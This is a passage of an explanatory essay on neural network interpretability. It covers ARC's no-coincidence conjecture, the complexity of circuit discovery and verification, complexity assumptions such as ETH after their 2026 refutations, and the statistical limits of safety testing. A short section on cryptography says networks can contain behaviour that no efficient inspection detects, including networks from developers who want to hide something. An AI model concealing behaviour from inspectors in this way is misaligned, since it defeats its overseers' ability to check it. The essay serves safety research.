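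A set of rules can be as capable as a language model, because a language model is itself a set of rules, consisting of a page of pseudocode and a very long list of weights. MYCIN, a well-known expert system for diagnosing infections, had only about 600 rules. Its weaknesses reflect how much its programmers managed to write down, which is far less than rules can express.

Cheng could reply that nobody can read a list that long. But then the argument shows only that a complete description of the model would be very long. A shorter description might leave out the phone numbers and keep the valuable abilities.

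Cheng also argues that human concepts are discrete while networks are continuous, so translating a network into human concepts always loses something essential. But these networks run on digital computers, which store every weight in a finite number of bits. Cheng then uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a model couldn't explain itself. That theorem is about proofs. It doesn't prevent a program from containing a full description of itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own source code.

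In at least one clear case, researchers have explained an ability that a network learned. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network represents numbers as angles and combines them using trigonometric identities, a method nobody had programmed into it. The task is trivial compared with what people use language models for, so whether more valuable abilities also have readable explanations remains an open empirical question.

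### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, is working on the assumption that something close to the opposite of Cheng's view is true. It starts from a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

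The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible logic circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. Each circuit takes in $3n$ bits and outputs $3n$ bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none would be about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do give none for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns every input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones.

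ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, and has two properties:

- For every circuit with the coincidence, the checker accepts some explanation whose length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random circuits, the checker accepts no explanation at all.

The checker is allowed to accept explanations for some circuits that lack the coincidence. If ARC required it never to do so, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most specialists doubt. That equality would mean, for instance, that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. The 99% version is a much weaker claim.

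The conjecture is still open. ARC suspects that, even if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out the possibility that some circuit has the property by pure luck. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Refuting one of those versions would therefore count against the original too.

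Even a proof would not directly cover neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) extends the idea to them informally, arguing that a trained network performs far better than a random one, which would be an outrageous coincidence unless something about its weights explained it. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. ARC's goal is compatible with the complexity gap theorem because ARC wants to explain particular facts about a network, such as its average score, and doesn't require the explanation to be simpler than the network.

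### Using explanations to estimate behaviour

An explanation that nobody can read could still be useful if a program could use it to make predictions. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only when three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about $10^{18}$ runs on random inputs to see a single catastrophe. But someone who knew about the three causes could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

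In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around this idea. Its "matching sampling principle" is that every network has an explanation that lets a program estimate the network's average outputs as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. The explanation's length must be at most proportional to the number of weights in the network. The program must work from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of that last requirement, so the principle is not yet a precise conjecture.

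Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for networks with random weights. Their method starts with a statistical summary of all the inputs, including averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes the summary, without running any input through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. They also proved that the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width, given a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, but only for networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions.

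This is a success, but a random network hasn't learned anything, so there is little to explain. ARC has reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In the 2026 overview, an ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, calls its agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

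### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who want explanations people can read usually look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they replace the activity of everything outside it with fixed values, such as zeros or averages, and check whether the output stays the same. This replacement is called patching. But several different circuits may pass this test.

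Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example with two yes-or-no inputs and six components, whose values are combined by addition in which 1 + 1 = 0:

$$\underbrace{x_2}_{v_1} \oplus \underbrace{x_1}_{v_2} \oplus \underbrace{x_1}_{v_3} \oplus \underbrace{(x_1 \oplus x_2)}_{v_4} \oplus \underbrace{(x_1 \oplus x_2)}_{v_5} \oplus \underbrace{(x_2 \oplus x_2)}_{v_6} = x_2$$

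Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 give the right output for every input. In five of these 16, every component is needed. One of the five is $v_1$ alone, which copies $x_2$. Each of the other four pairs a copy of $x_1$ with a copy of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, so that $x_1$ cancels out. So two different explanations fit perfectly: "it copies the second input" and "it compares the inputs, then corrects for the first". Asking which one the network uses doesn't help, because removing any of the first five components from the full network changes its output.

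The same thing happens in trained networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks trained to compute logic gates, with two inputs and two hidden layers, which are small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. One set of searches counted the circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly with at least 30% of the network removed, then counted the ways to interpret each circuit. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Another set started with candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement them. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit it in more than one place.

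These networks are tiny, but larger ones have far more components to combine, so their explanations probably aren't usually unique. Any of the rival circuits is enough to predict the output. But the choice of circuit matters to someone who wants to change the network, because two circuits can give the same output for every input and still imply different effects from deleting a neuron.

Even a list of the inputs that matter may not be unique. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proved that exactly one smallest set of inputs determines a system's decisions if every combination of input values can occur. But if two sensors always agree, either one can be dropped. Simas examined a digit classifier that reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine every decision on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary across all $4^{16}$ (about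 4.3 billion) possible images. An explanation based on the test images would have left out four blocks that can change the answer.

### The cost of explaining one decision

Suppose the bank's network refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to answer questions the applicant might ask, for three types of classifier with yes-or-no inputs. The three types are decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, linear classifiers, which compare a weighted total with a threshold, and neural networks.

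| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most $k$ answers reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular answers guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most $k$ answers that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| If some answers are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

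$\Sigma_2^p$ is a class of problems that specialists believe to be harder than NP, and #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. It's easy to find the fewest changes that would reverse a linear classifier's decision. One can calculate how far each change would move the total toward the threshold, then make the most effective changes first until the total crosses it. No such method works for networks in general, because the effect of one change can depend on all the others.

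The completeness results are unconditional, but Barceló and colleagues assume P ≠ NP and similar conjectures when they conclude from them that networks are less interpretable than the other two types. They don't claim that theirs is the only sensible meaning of "interpretable". The table also shows that finding the shortest reason for a decision is NP-complete for decision diagrams but fast for linear classifiers, which may surprise readers who think decision trees explain themselves.

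They also proved, under a further assumption, that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. Questions about shallow networks can still be hard. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification can be NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

Knowing a system's structure can make a hard question manageable. Simas proved that it is coNP-complete to check whether even one input can be dropped without affecting a system's decisions. But the digit classifier was a decision tree, so Simas could answer this for all 4.3 billion images by comparing the tree's branches.

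### Searching for the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask similar questions about the inside of a network. Their queries include:

- **Sufficient circuits:** which small set of neurons reproduces the output on its own?
- **Ablation:** which small set of neurons changes the output when someone removes it?
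- **Clamping and patching:** which neurons change the output when someone fixes their activity, or replaces it with activity from a different input?
- **Gnostic neurons:** which neurons respond strongly to every example in one group and to none in another?

Gnostic neurons are easy to find by running the network on all the examples and looking at the activations. Finding a small sufficient circuit, however, is NP-hard, even if the circuit only has to work for one input. If it must work for every input, even checking a proposed circuit requires the kind of verification that is already NP-hard or coNP-hard. Many of these queries are also hard to answer approximately, so a fast method that always finds a circuit close to the smallest size is unlikely to exist.

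Limiting the size or depth of the network or circuit usually doesn't make the problem much easier. If the circuit's size is fixed at ten neurons, the number of possible circuits grows polynomially, as the tenth power of the network's size, but a network of 1,000 neurons already has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ of them, far too many to check. Adolfi and colleagues proved, under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, that many queries remain intractable even when features of the network or circuit are small. Limiting the size of the whole network does help, but only because one can then check every possible circuit.

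All these results are about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to explain. They could also be harder to read than their behaviour suggests. ARC points out that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program that conceals how it works from anyone who reads the code with limited computing power. A network scrambled this way might have an explanation that nobody could find from its weights. Nobody has shown that ordinary training has this effect, but this possibility is why ARC wants to record structure as training creates it.

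### Circuits with proven guarantees

A less ambitious goal is to find a circuit that is provably faithful, even if it isn't the smallest. Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. A verifier tries to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every input in some region, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph. The researchers can also prove that the circuit stays faithful for every combination of values that the components outside it could take on inputs from such a region.

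They did this for image classifiers using α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition. Circuits that earlier methods had tested only on samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

The number of proofs required depends on how small the circuit has to be. Adolfi and colleagues devised a quick search that puts the components in some order and considers removing them one by one. The full network is faithful to itself. If nothing useful remains once every component is gone, then at some point removing one more component must turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. The search finds such a point by testing the circuit halfway along, then repeating the process in the half where the change must occur. This takes about ten tests with 1,000 components and about 20 with a million.

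The result is called quasi-minimal because at least one of its components is essential, though many others may be unnecessary. In the toy example, the set from $v_1$ to $v_5$ is quasi-minimal, although $v_1$ would be enough. A slower method removes components one at a time until every remaining one is essential, which can take on the order of a million tests for 1,000 components. In the toy example, this method may still stop at $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit, even though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not.

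This last problem disappears if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful, a condition that the toy example violates. The condition also gives a way to find the smallest faithful circuit. A set of components is *blocking* if removing the whole set from the network leaves an unfaithful circuit. Under this condition, every faithful circuit includes at least one component from every blocking set, and any circuit that does so is faithful. If a search finds three blocking sets, no two of which share a component, every faithful circuit has at least three components. Finding the smallest circuit can still be slow in the worst case, but small blocking sets can rule out many candidates quickly.

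Every test is itself a verification problem, so these guarantees don't yet extend to large language models.

### Faster searches without guarantees

For language models, researchers measure how much each connection matters on a sample of prompts. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, an automatic method that tests connections one at a time and removes those with little effect. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections at the level of detail they used. For the task of completing a phrase such as "the war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of them, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

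Testing each connection separately is slow. Later in 2023, Aaquib Syed and colleagues showed that gradients, which training uses to adjust weights, can estimate the effects of all connections at once. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. The estimates are inexact because they assume a connection's effect is roughly proportional to the change in its activity.

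In 2024, Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues developed Edge Pruning, which trains an adjustable switch for every connection so as to turn off as many as possible. They applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model about 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. For one task, they found two circuits, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with examples, that matched the full model's performance with more than 99.96% of the connections removed.

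These searches are fast enough for fairly large models because they drop the requirements that make the problem hard. They don't guarantee that the circuit is the smallest or the only one, or that it will match the model on other prompts. The circuits may also be too large to understand. The two in CodeLlama-13B each have more than a thousand connections, and someone still has to work out what those connections do.

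## The unproved assumptions behind hardness results

Most claims that a task takes too long for any computer combine a proof with an unproved assumption. For network verification, a reduction proves that any fast method would also give a fast method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses can all be satisfied together. Researchers assume that 3-SAT has no fast method.

Nobody knows how to prove such an assumption. One approach is to show that a problem needs a circuit with very many logic gates. P ≠ NP would follow if some problem in NP needed circuits whose gate count grows faster than every fixed power of the input's length. But according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), nobody has proved even that a problem in NP needs circuits whose gate count grows faster than linearly with the input's length.

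Researchers therefore choose an assumption and work out what follows from it. Lance Fortnow defended this practice in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He conceded that some popular assumptions, including the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, were strong enough to doubt, but thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, the first turned out to be false and the second true.

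### Weaker and stronger assumptions

P ≠ NP is a fairly weak assumption, so it is relatively safe, but it leaves a wide range of running times possible. It rules out a verifier whose running time is a fixed power of the network's size $n$, but not one that takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps. For $n = 300$ that is about $10^{20}$ steps, compared with $10^{90}$ for $2^n$. To rule out such a verifier, researchers have to make a stronger assumption, which is more likely to be false.

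| Assumption | What it says | Results about networks that use it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 3-SAT has no method that takes at most a fixed power of the input's size | No fast general method for verifying networks or finding their smallest circuits | Open |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Finding $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people gets much harder as $k$ grows | Some circuit searches stay hard even when the circuit is small | Open |
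| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$ | More exact estimates of how long verification must take | False |
| Strong ETH (SETH) | With long enough clauses, no method is much better than trying all $2^n$ combinations | The cost of running a transformer on long texts | False |
| Security of particular cryptographic systems | Randomly generated keys are hard to break | Some networks can hide behaviour | Depends on the system |

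Each of the first three assumptions follows from the one below it. The cryptographic assumptions also imply P ≠ NP, but they don't fit neatly into this order because they concern typical cases instead of the hardest ones.

### The refutation of ETH

A formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ possible combinations of values, but algorithms that avoid trying them all have long been known. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the example of a 1985 algorithm that takes about $1.618^n$ steps. For 100 variables, this reduces $10^{30}$ steps to about $10^{21}$. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. ETH allows for algorithms with a base below 1.618, but implies that no single algorithm takes fewer than $c^n$ steps for every $c$ above 1 once $n$ is large enough.

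In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that do. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a factor that is a fixed power of the formula's size, is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent is $n$ times a factor that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for every fixed $c > 0$. This contradicts ETH. It also contradicts SETH, because the algorithm works for any fixed clause length.

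Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, after writing 14 million tokens. Both companies published computer-checked proofs. Researchers soon produced simpler proofs, including an 18-page elementary one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

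### A faster algorithm that is useless in practice

The new algorithm's advantage grows extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and use base-2 logarithms, the factor multiplying $n$ is 1 when $n$ is 65,536 and falls to one half only when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$.

The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from its parameters that it is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to improve on exhaustive search. A simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search up to an even higher limit. The result therefore gives people solving real formulas no reason to change the software they used before October.

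A proof that P = NP could also be useless in practice, because the algorithm might be too slow for anyone to use, as Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity. Conversely, existing software could solve the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP, just as some verifiers settled all 100 of the competition's networks built from 3-SAT formulas. An asymptotic theorem, whether about ease or difficulty, is therefore weak evidence about a network of a particular size.

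### What remains of the results based on ETH

Proofs of NP-hardness never used ETH, so they are unaffected. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up NP problems in general. Fortnow gives Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman as examples, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the algorithm to help. Verifying networks probably has the same difficulty, because the formula would have to represent all the arithmetic on the weights.

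If ETH is false, the more exact lower bounds on running time lose their support. For example, the reduction in Sälzer and Lange's repaired proof turns a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network with about $N = m + 2n$ ReLUs. Under ETH, no verifier could handle all such networks in $2^{o(N)}$ steps, where $o(N)$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than $N$. Without ETH, this bound might still be true, but it would need a different proof.

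*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a slightly weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT cannot be solved in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because their exponent is smaller than $n$ only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$.

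Brunner and colleagues proved that many ETH-based bounds still hold under SH with slightly smaller exponents. In the verification example, their theorem rules out a method that takes $2^{N^{0.99}}$ steps. For a million ReLUs, $N^{0.99}$ is about 871,000, so little is lost. The main loss is that SH cannot distinguish exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor.

SH is also unproved, and after October it would be unwise to treat it as certain. Brunner and colleagues list even weaker hypotheses to use if SH is false.

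Some results based on SETH need only one of its consequences. In attention, the step in which a transformer mixes information between tokens, the standard method compares every pair of tokens, so doubling a text's length quadruples the work. Researchers had used SETH to argue that no method can do much better on the hardest inputs. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) points out that their proofs need only the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. This is roughly the assumption that no algorithm can take much fewer than $n^2$ steps to search $n$ strings of bits for two that never have a 1 in the same position. The hypothesis follows from SETH and could be true even if SETH is false, but it is also unproved, so these lower bounds on the computation a transformer needs remain conditional theorems.

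### When only a small part is hard to find

A researcher looking for a circuit of ten neurons may hope that a small circuit is easy to find. Parameterized complexity is the theory of when this is true. It expresses running time in terms of both the input size, $n$, and a second number, $k$, such as the size of the circuit.

Some problems can be solved in time that grows exponentially only in $k$. Suppose we want to choose at most $k$ people so that every friendship in a group of $n$ includes at least one of them. We pick any friendship that isn't covered yet, choose one of the two friends, and repeat. Each step has two options and there are at most $k$ steps, so we need to explore at most $2^k$ sequences of choices. For $k = 10$ that is 1,024, however large the group is.

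Nobody knows a comparable method for finding a clique, a set of $k$ people who are all friends with one another. Trying every set of $k$ among $n$ people takes about $n^k$ steps. FPT ≠ W[1] is the assumption that no method can find a clique in $F(k)\,n^c$ steps, where $F$ is any computable function and $c$ stays fixed as $k$ grows. Adolfi and colleagues relied on an assumption of this kind to conclude that many circuit searches stay hard even for small circuits. Barceló and colleagues also used one to compare deep networks with shallow ones.

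ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation of ETH removes one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. But FPT ≠ W[1] may still be true, because nobody has shown that it implies ETH. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that direct translations between cliques and 3-SAT do not connect the two closely enough to prove this. A related assumption, FPT ≠ M[1], was also refuted, because it is equivalent to one version of ETH.

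The refutation also made the conclusions about cliques less precise. Under ETH, the exponent of $n$ had to grow in proportion to $k$, so trying every set was close to the best possible method. FPT ≠ W[1] implies only that the exponent cannot stay fixed as $k$ grows. A method that takes $n^{\sqrt{k}}$ steps would still be possible, for instance. For $k = 100$, that is $n^{10}$ steps instead of $n^{100}$. Molter recovered many other ETH-based bounds from FPT ≠ W[1], including seven with new proofs, though most have an extra technical condition.

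### How strong the case for P ≠ NP is

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The usual evidence for P ≠ NP is that many people have looked for fast methods and failed. The same kind of evidence supported ETH and two other assumptions that were refuted in October. William Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes one of them, the conjecture that finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps. Anthropic found a method that takes about $n^{1.9992}$. Ignoring constant factors, this saves less than 2% of the work for a list of a billion numbers, but it refutes the conjecture. The other conjecture was about finding shortest paths in networks such as road maps, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

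Gasarch had believed all three false conjectures, but he had a better reason to believe P ≠ NP. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to 3-SAT in this sense, while only 15 to 20 were known to be equivalent to the problem of finding numbers that add to zero. P ≠ NP is also a much weaker claim than the false conjectures. It only rules out 3-SAT algorithms whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of $n$, and the new algorithm is still far slower than that.

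The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95% after ETH was refuted. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised it to 96% after models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

VP ≠ VNP is about two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table. For the table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, the determinant formula has an enormous number of terms, but it remains easy to compute because many of them can be combined. A new theorem from Anthropic shows that no comparable saving exists for permanents if the only operations allowed are addition and multiplication. An $n \times n$ permanent needs at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ of these operations, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. This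 is more than any fixed power of $n$, though far below the roughly $2^n$ that the best known methods use.

This theorem is unconditional, but ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so they may have shortcuts that it doesn't cover. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives an example of how different the two settings can be. A fast randomised test can tell whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero, but the corresponding question about logic circuits is NP-complete. VP ≠ VNP does not make any of the hardness results about neural networks unconditional.

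Experts disagree about when a proof of P ≠ NP might come. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson wrote in late November that a proof felt close for the first time, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *AI's assault on the impossible*. A reader of Fortnow's post objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow is in effect confident that people would have failed for centuries. That is a good objection, given what happened in October and November. A proof would make the conditional conclusions about verification unconditional, but they would still be about the worst case.

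### Cryptography and hidden behaviour

Designers of encryption systems assume that a randomly chosen key is nearly always hard to break, because a system is useless if only a few of its keys are. This assumption could be false even if P ≠ NP.

One theorem shows that, if such assumptions hold, some networks can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection detects. No efficient inspection method could then be guaranteed to work on every network, including those from a developer who wants to hide something. The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces networks with this behaviour.

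The support for a theorem of this kind depends on which cryptographic problem it assumes to be hard. Many modern systems use lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. An attacker typically has to find a grid point close to a given position, using an unhelpful description of the grid. Structured lattices have algebraic symmetry that unstructured ones lack. This symmetry makes encryption more efficient but might also help an attacker.

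On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this symmetry. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ for a fixed number of structured components, each of size $n$. This grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. Aaronson's first reaction, in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), was that these structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. An update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) qualified this by adding that the running time also grows exponentially with a power of the number of components.

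The algorithm does not threaten encryption in use today. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standard systems use components of size 256, 512 or 1,024, but the attack helps only at extremely large sizes. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two main standards this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Older attacks need less computation but are also far from feasible. CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon.

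Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. Theorems about hidden behaviour that assume unstructured lattice problems are hard are therefore better supported than before November, while those that assume structured lattice problems are hard have lost some support, at least where the inspector might have a large quantum computer.

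## What testing can and cannot establish

Developers seldom prove anything about a large model before releasing it. Instead, they run it on many examples and count the failures. This is a good way to learn about common behaviour, but arithmetic limits what it can establish about rare behaviour, and no number of tests gives certainty about conditions the tests leave out.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs. We test it on $n$ independent inputs from the same source as the ones it will meet in use. The chance that it passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so a clean result lets us reject that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The largest value we cannot reject is given by

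$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.03%. If people use the system a billion times a day, up to 300,000 of those uses could fail. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show this. Reducing the limit to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests. A single failure in $n$ tests raises the limit on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$.

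This rule is proven and holds whatever is inside the system, but its assumptions often fail in practice. If a grader notices only half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to $6/n$. The tests must also be independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions asked 100 times each, the system could still regularly fail on 3% of new questions.

### Life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for flight-critical components is a failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would need about 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli,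 1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure reliability at this level.

They also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing. One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this still requires far too many tests. The other is to run several separately written programs side by side. If three programs each fail on one flight in 1,000, and fail independently, all three will fail on the same flight only once in a billion flights. But confirming that degree of independence would also take an enormous number of tests. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found evidence against independence when they ran a million tests on 27 separately written versions of one program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

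Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest". In a standard Bayesian calculation, if we start with almost no knowledge of a program's failure rate and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

These results apply to testing alone. Other evidence, such as a proof that covers all inputs, can justify more confidence, and many uses of AI don't require a failure rate nearly as low as one in a billion.

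### Conditions that the tests leave out

The 3/n rule assumes the tests resemble actual use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow. Someone who lives in a snowy region may then encounter snow on nearly every trip, though the tests hardly covered it.

Srivastava's first theorem is about an evaluator who tests on random inputs and sees only the outputs. Imagine two cars that behave identically except in snow, where one of them is dangerous. Snow occurs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test drives and at least a fraction $\delta$ of real ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harm per drive is greater by $L$ when the dangerous car drives in snow. After $m$ tests, any method of estimating the harm in real use has, for at least one of the cars, an expected error of at least

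$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the chance that no test drive includes snow. In that case the two cars produce identical results, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart. If snow occurs on one test drive in 10,000, then 1,000 drives have a 90% chance of missing it. For someone who always drives in snow, with $L = 1$, the error is at least 0.23. (A slightly tighter version of the same argument doubles this.)

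An evaluator who can choose the tests would simply drive in snow. The second theorem therefore considers failures that follow no visible pattern. The failing inputs are a random set that contains each input with probability $\varepsilon$, so every test has the same small chance of finding one, however cleverly the evaluator uses the earlier results. The expected error in the worst case is then at least

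$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

This argument applies only when real use is spread over far more inputs than the evaluator can try, as it is with language models. With the same numbers as before, the minimum error is only about 0.00002, because failures of this kind are as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava restores the large gap for evaluators who choose their tests, but only by assuming that certain cryptographic functions are hard to invert, so that result is a conditional theorem. All three results concern the worst case, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

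Srivastava's last theorem is that white-box access avoids these limits. The evaluator has a probe that reads the model's internal activity and detects, with known accuracy, whether an input is of the dangerous kind. According to the theorem, if the probe is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, about 49,000 samples are enough to estimate the harm in real use to within 0.05, with 95% confidence.

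However, the proof's formula for correcting the probe's errors is wrong. If 10% of inputs are dangerous, the probe is 90% accurate, and harm is 1 on dangerous inputs and 0 on the rest, the formula gives a harm of 0.56 on dangerous inputs instead of 1. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator has samples from real use. Anyone with such samples could run the model on them and average the harm, and 738 samples would give the same precision without a probe. The samples are therefore the main reason the evaluator escapes the limits in the first two theorems. White-box access does put an evaluator outside those theorems, which assume that only outputs are visible, but Srivastava has not shown that this access is enough by itself.

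### What an evaluator can distinguish

Testing also depends on whoever marks the answers. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, develops a theory of this in which each system, whether it is taking the test or marking it, partitions all possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. One system is sharper than another if it draws every distinction the other draws and at least one more.

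A system that cannot tell two questions apart must answer both in the same way. If no single answer is right for both, a test that includes both will produce at least one wrong answer, so passing it shows that the system can tell them apart. But a pass cannot rule out that the system also draws finer distinctions, because the evaluator may be unable to see them. Mahran proves that, even if an evaluator tries every input, a pass certifies only that the system draws distinctions at least as fine as the evaluator's.

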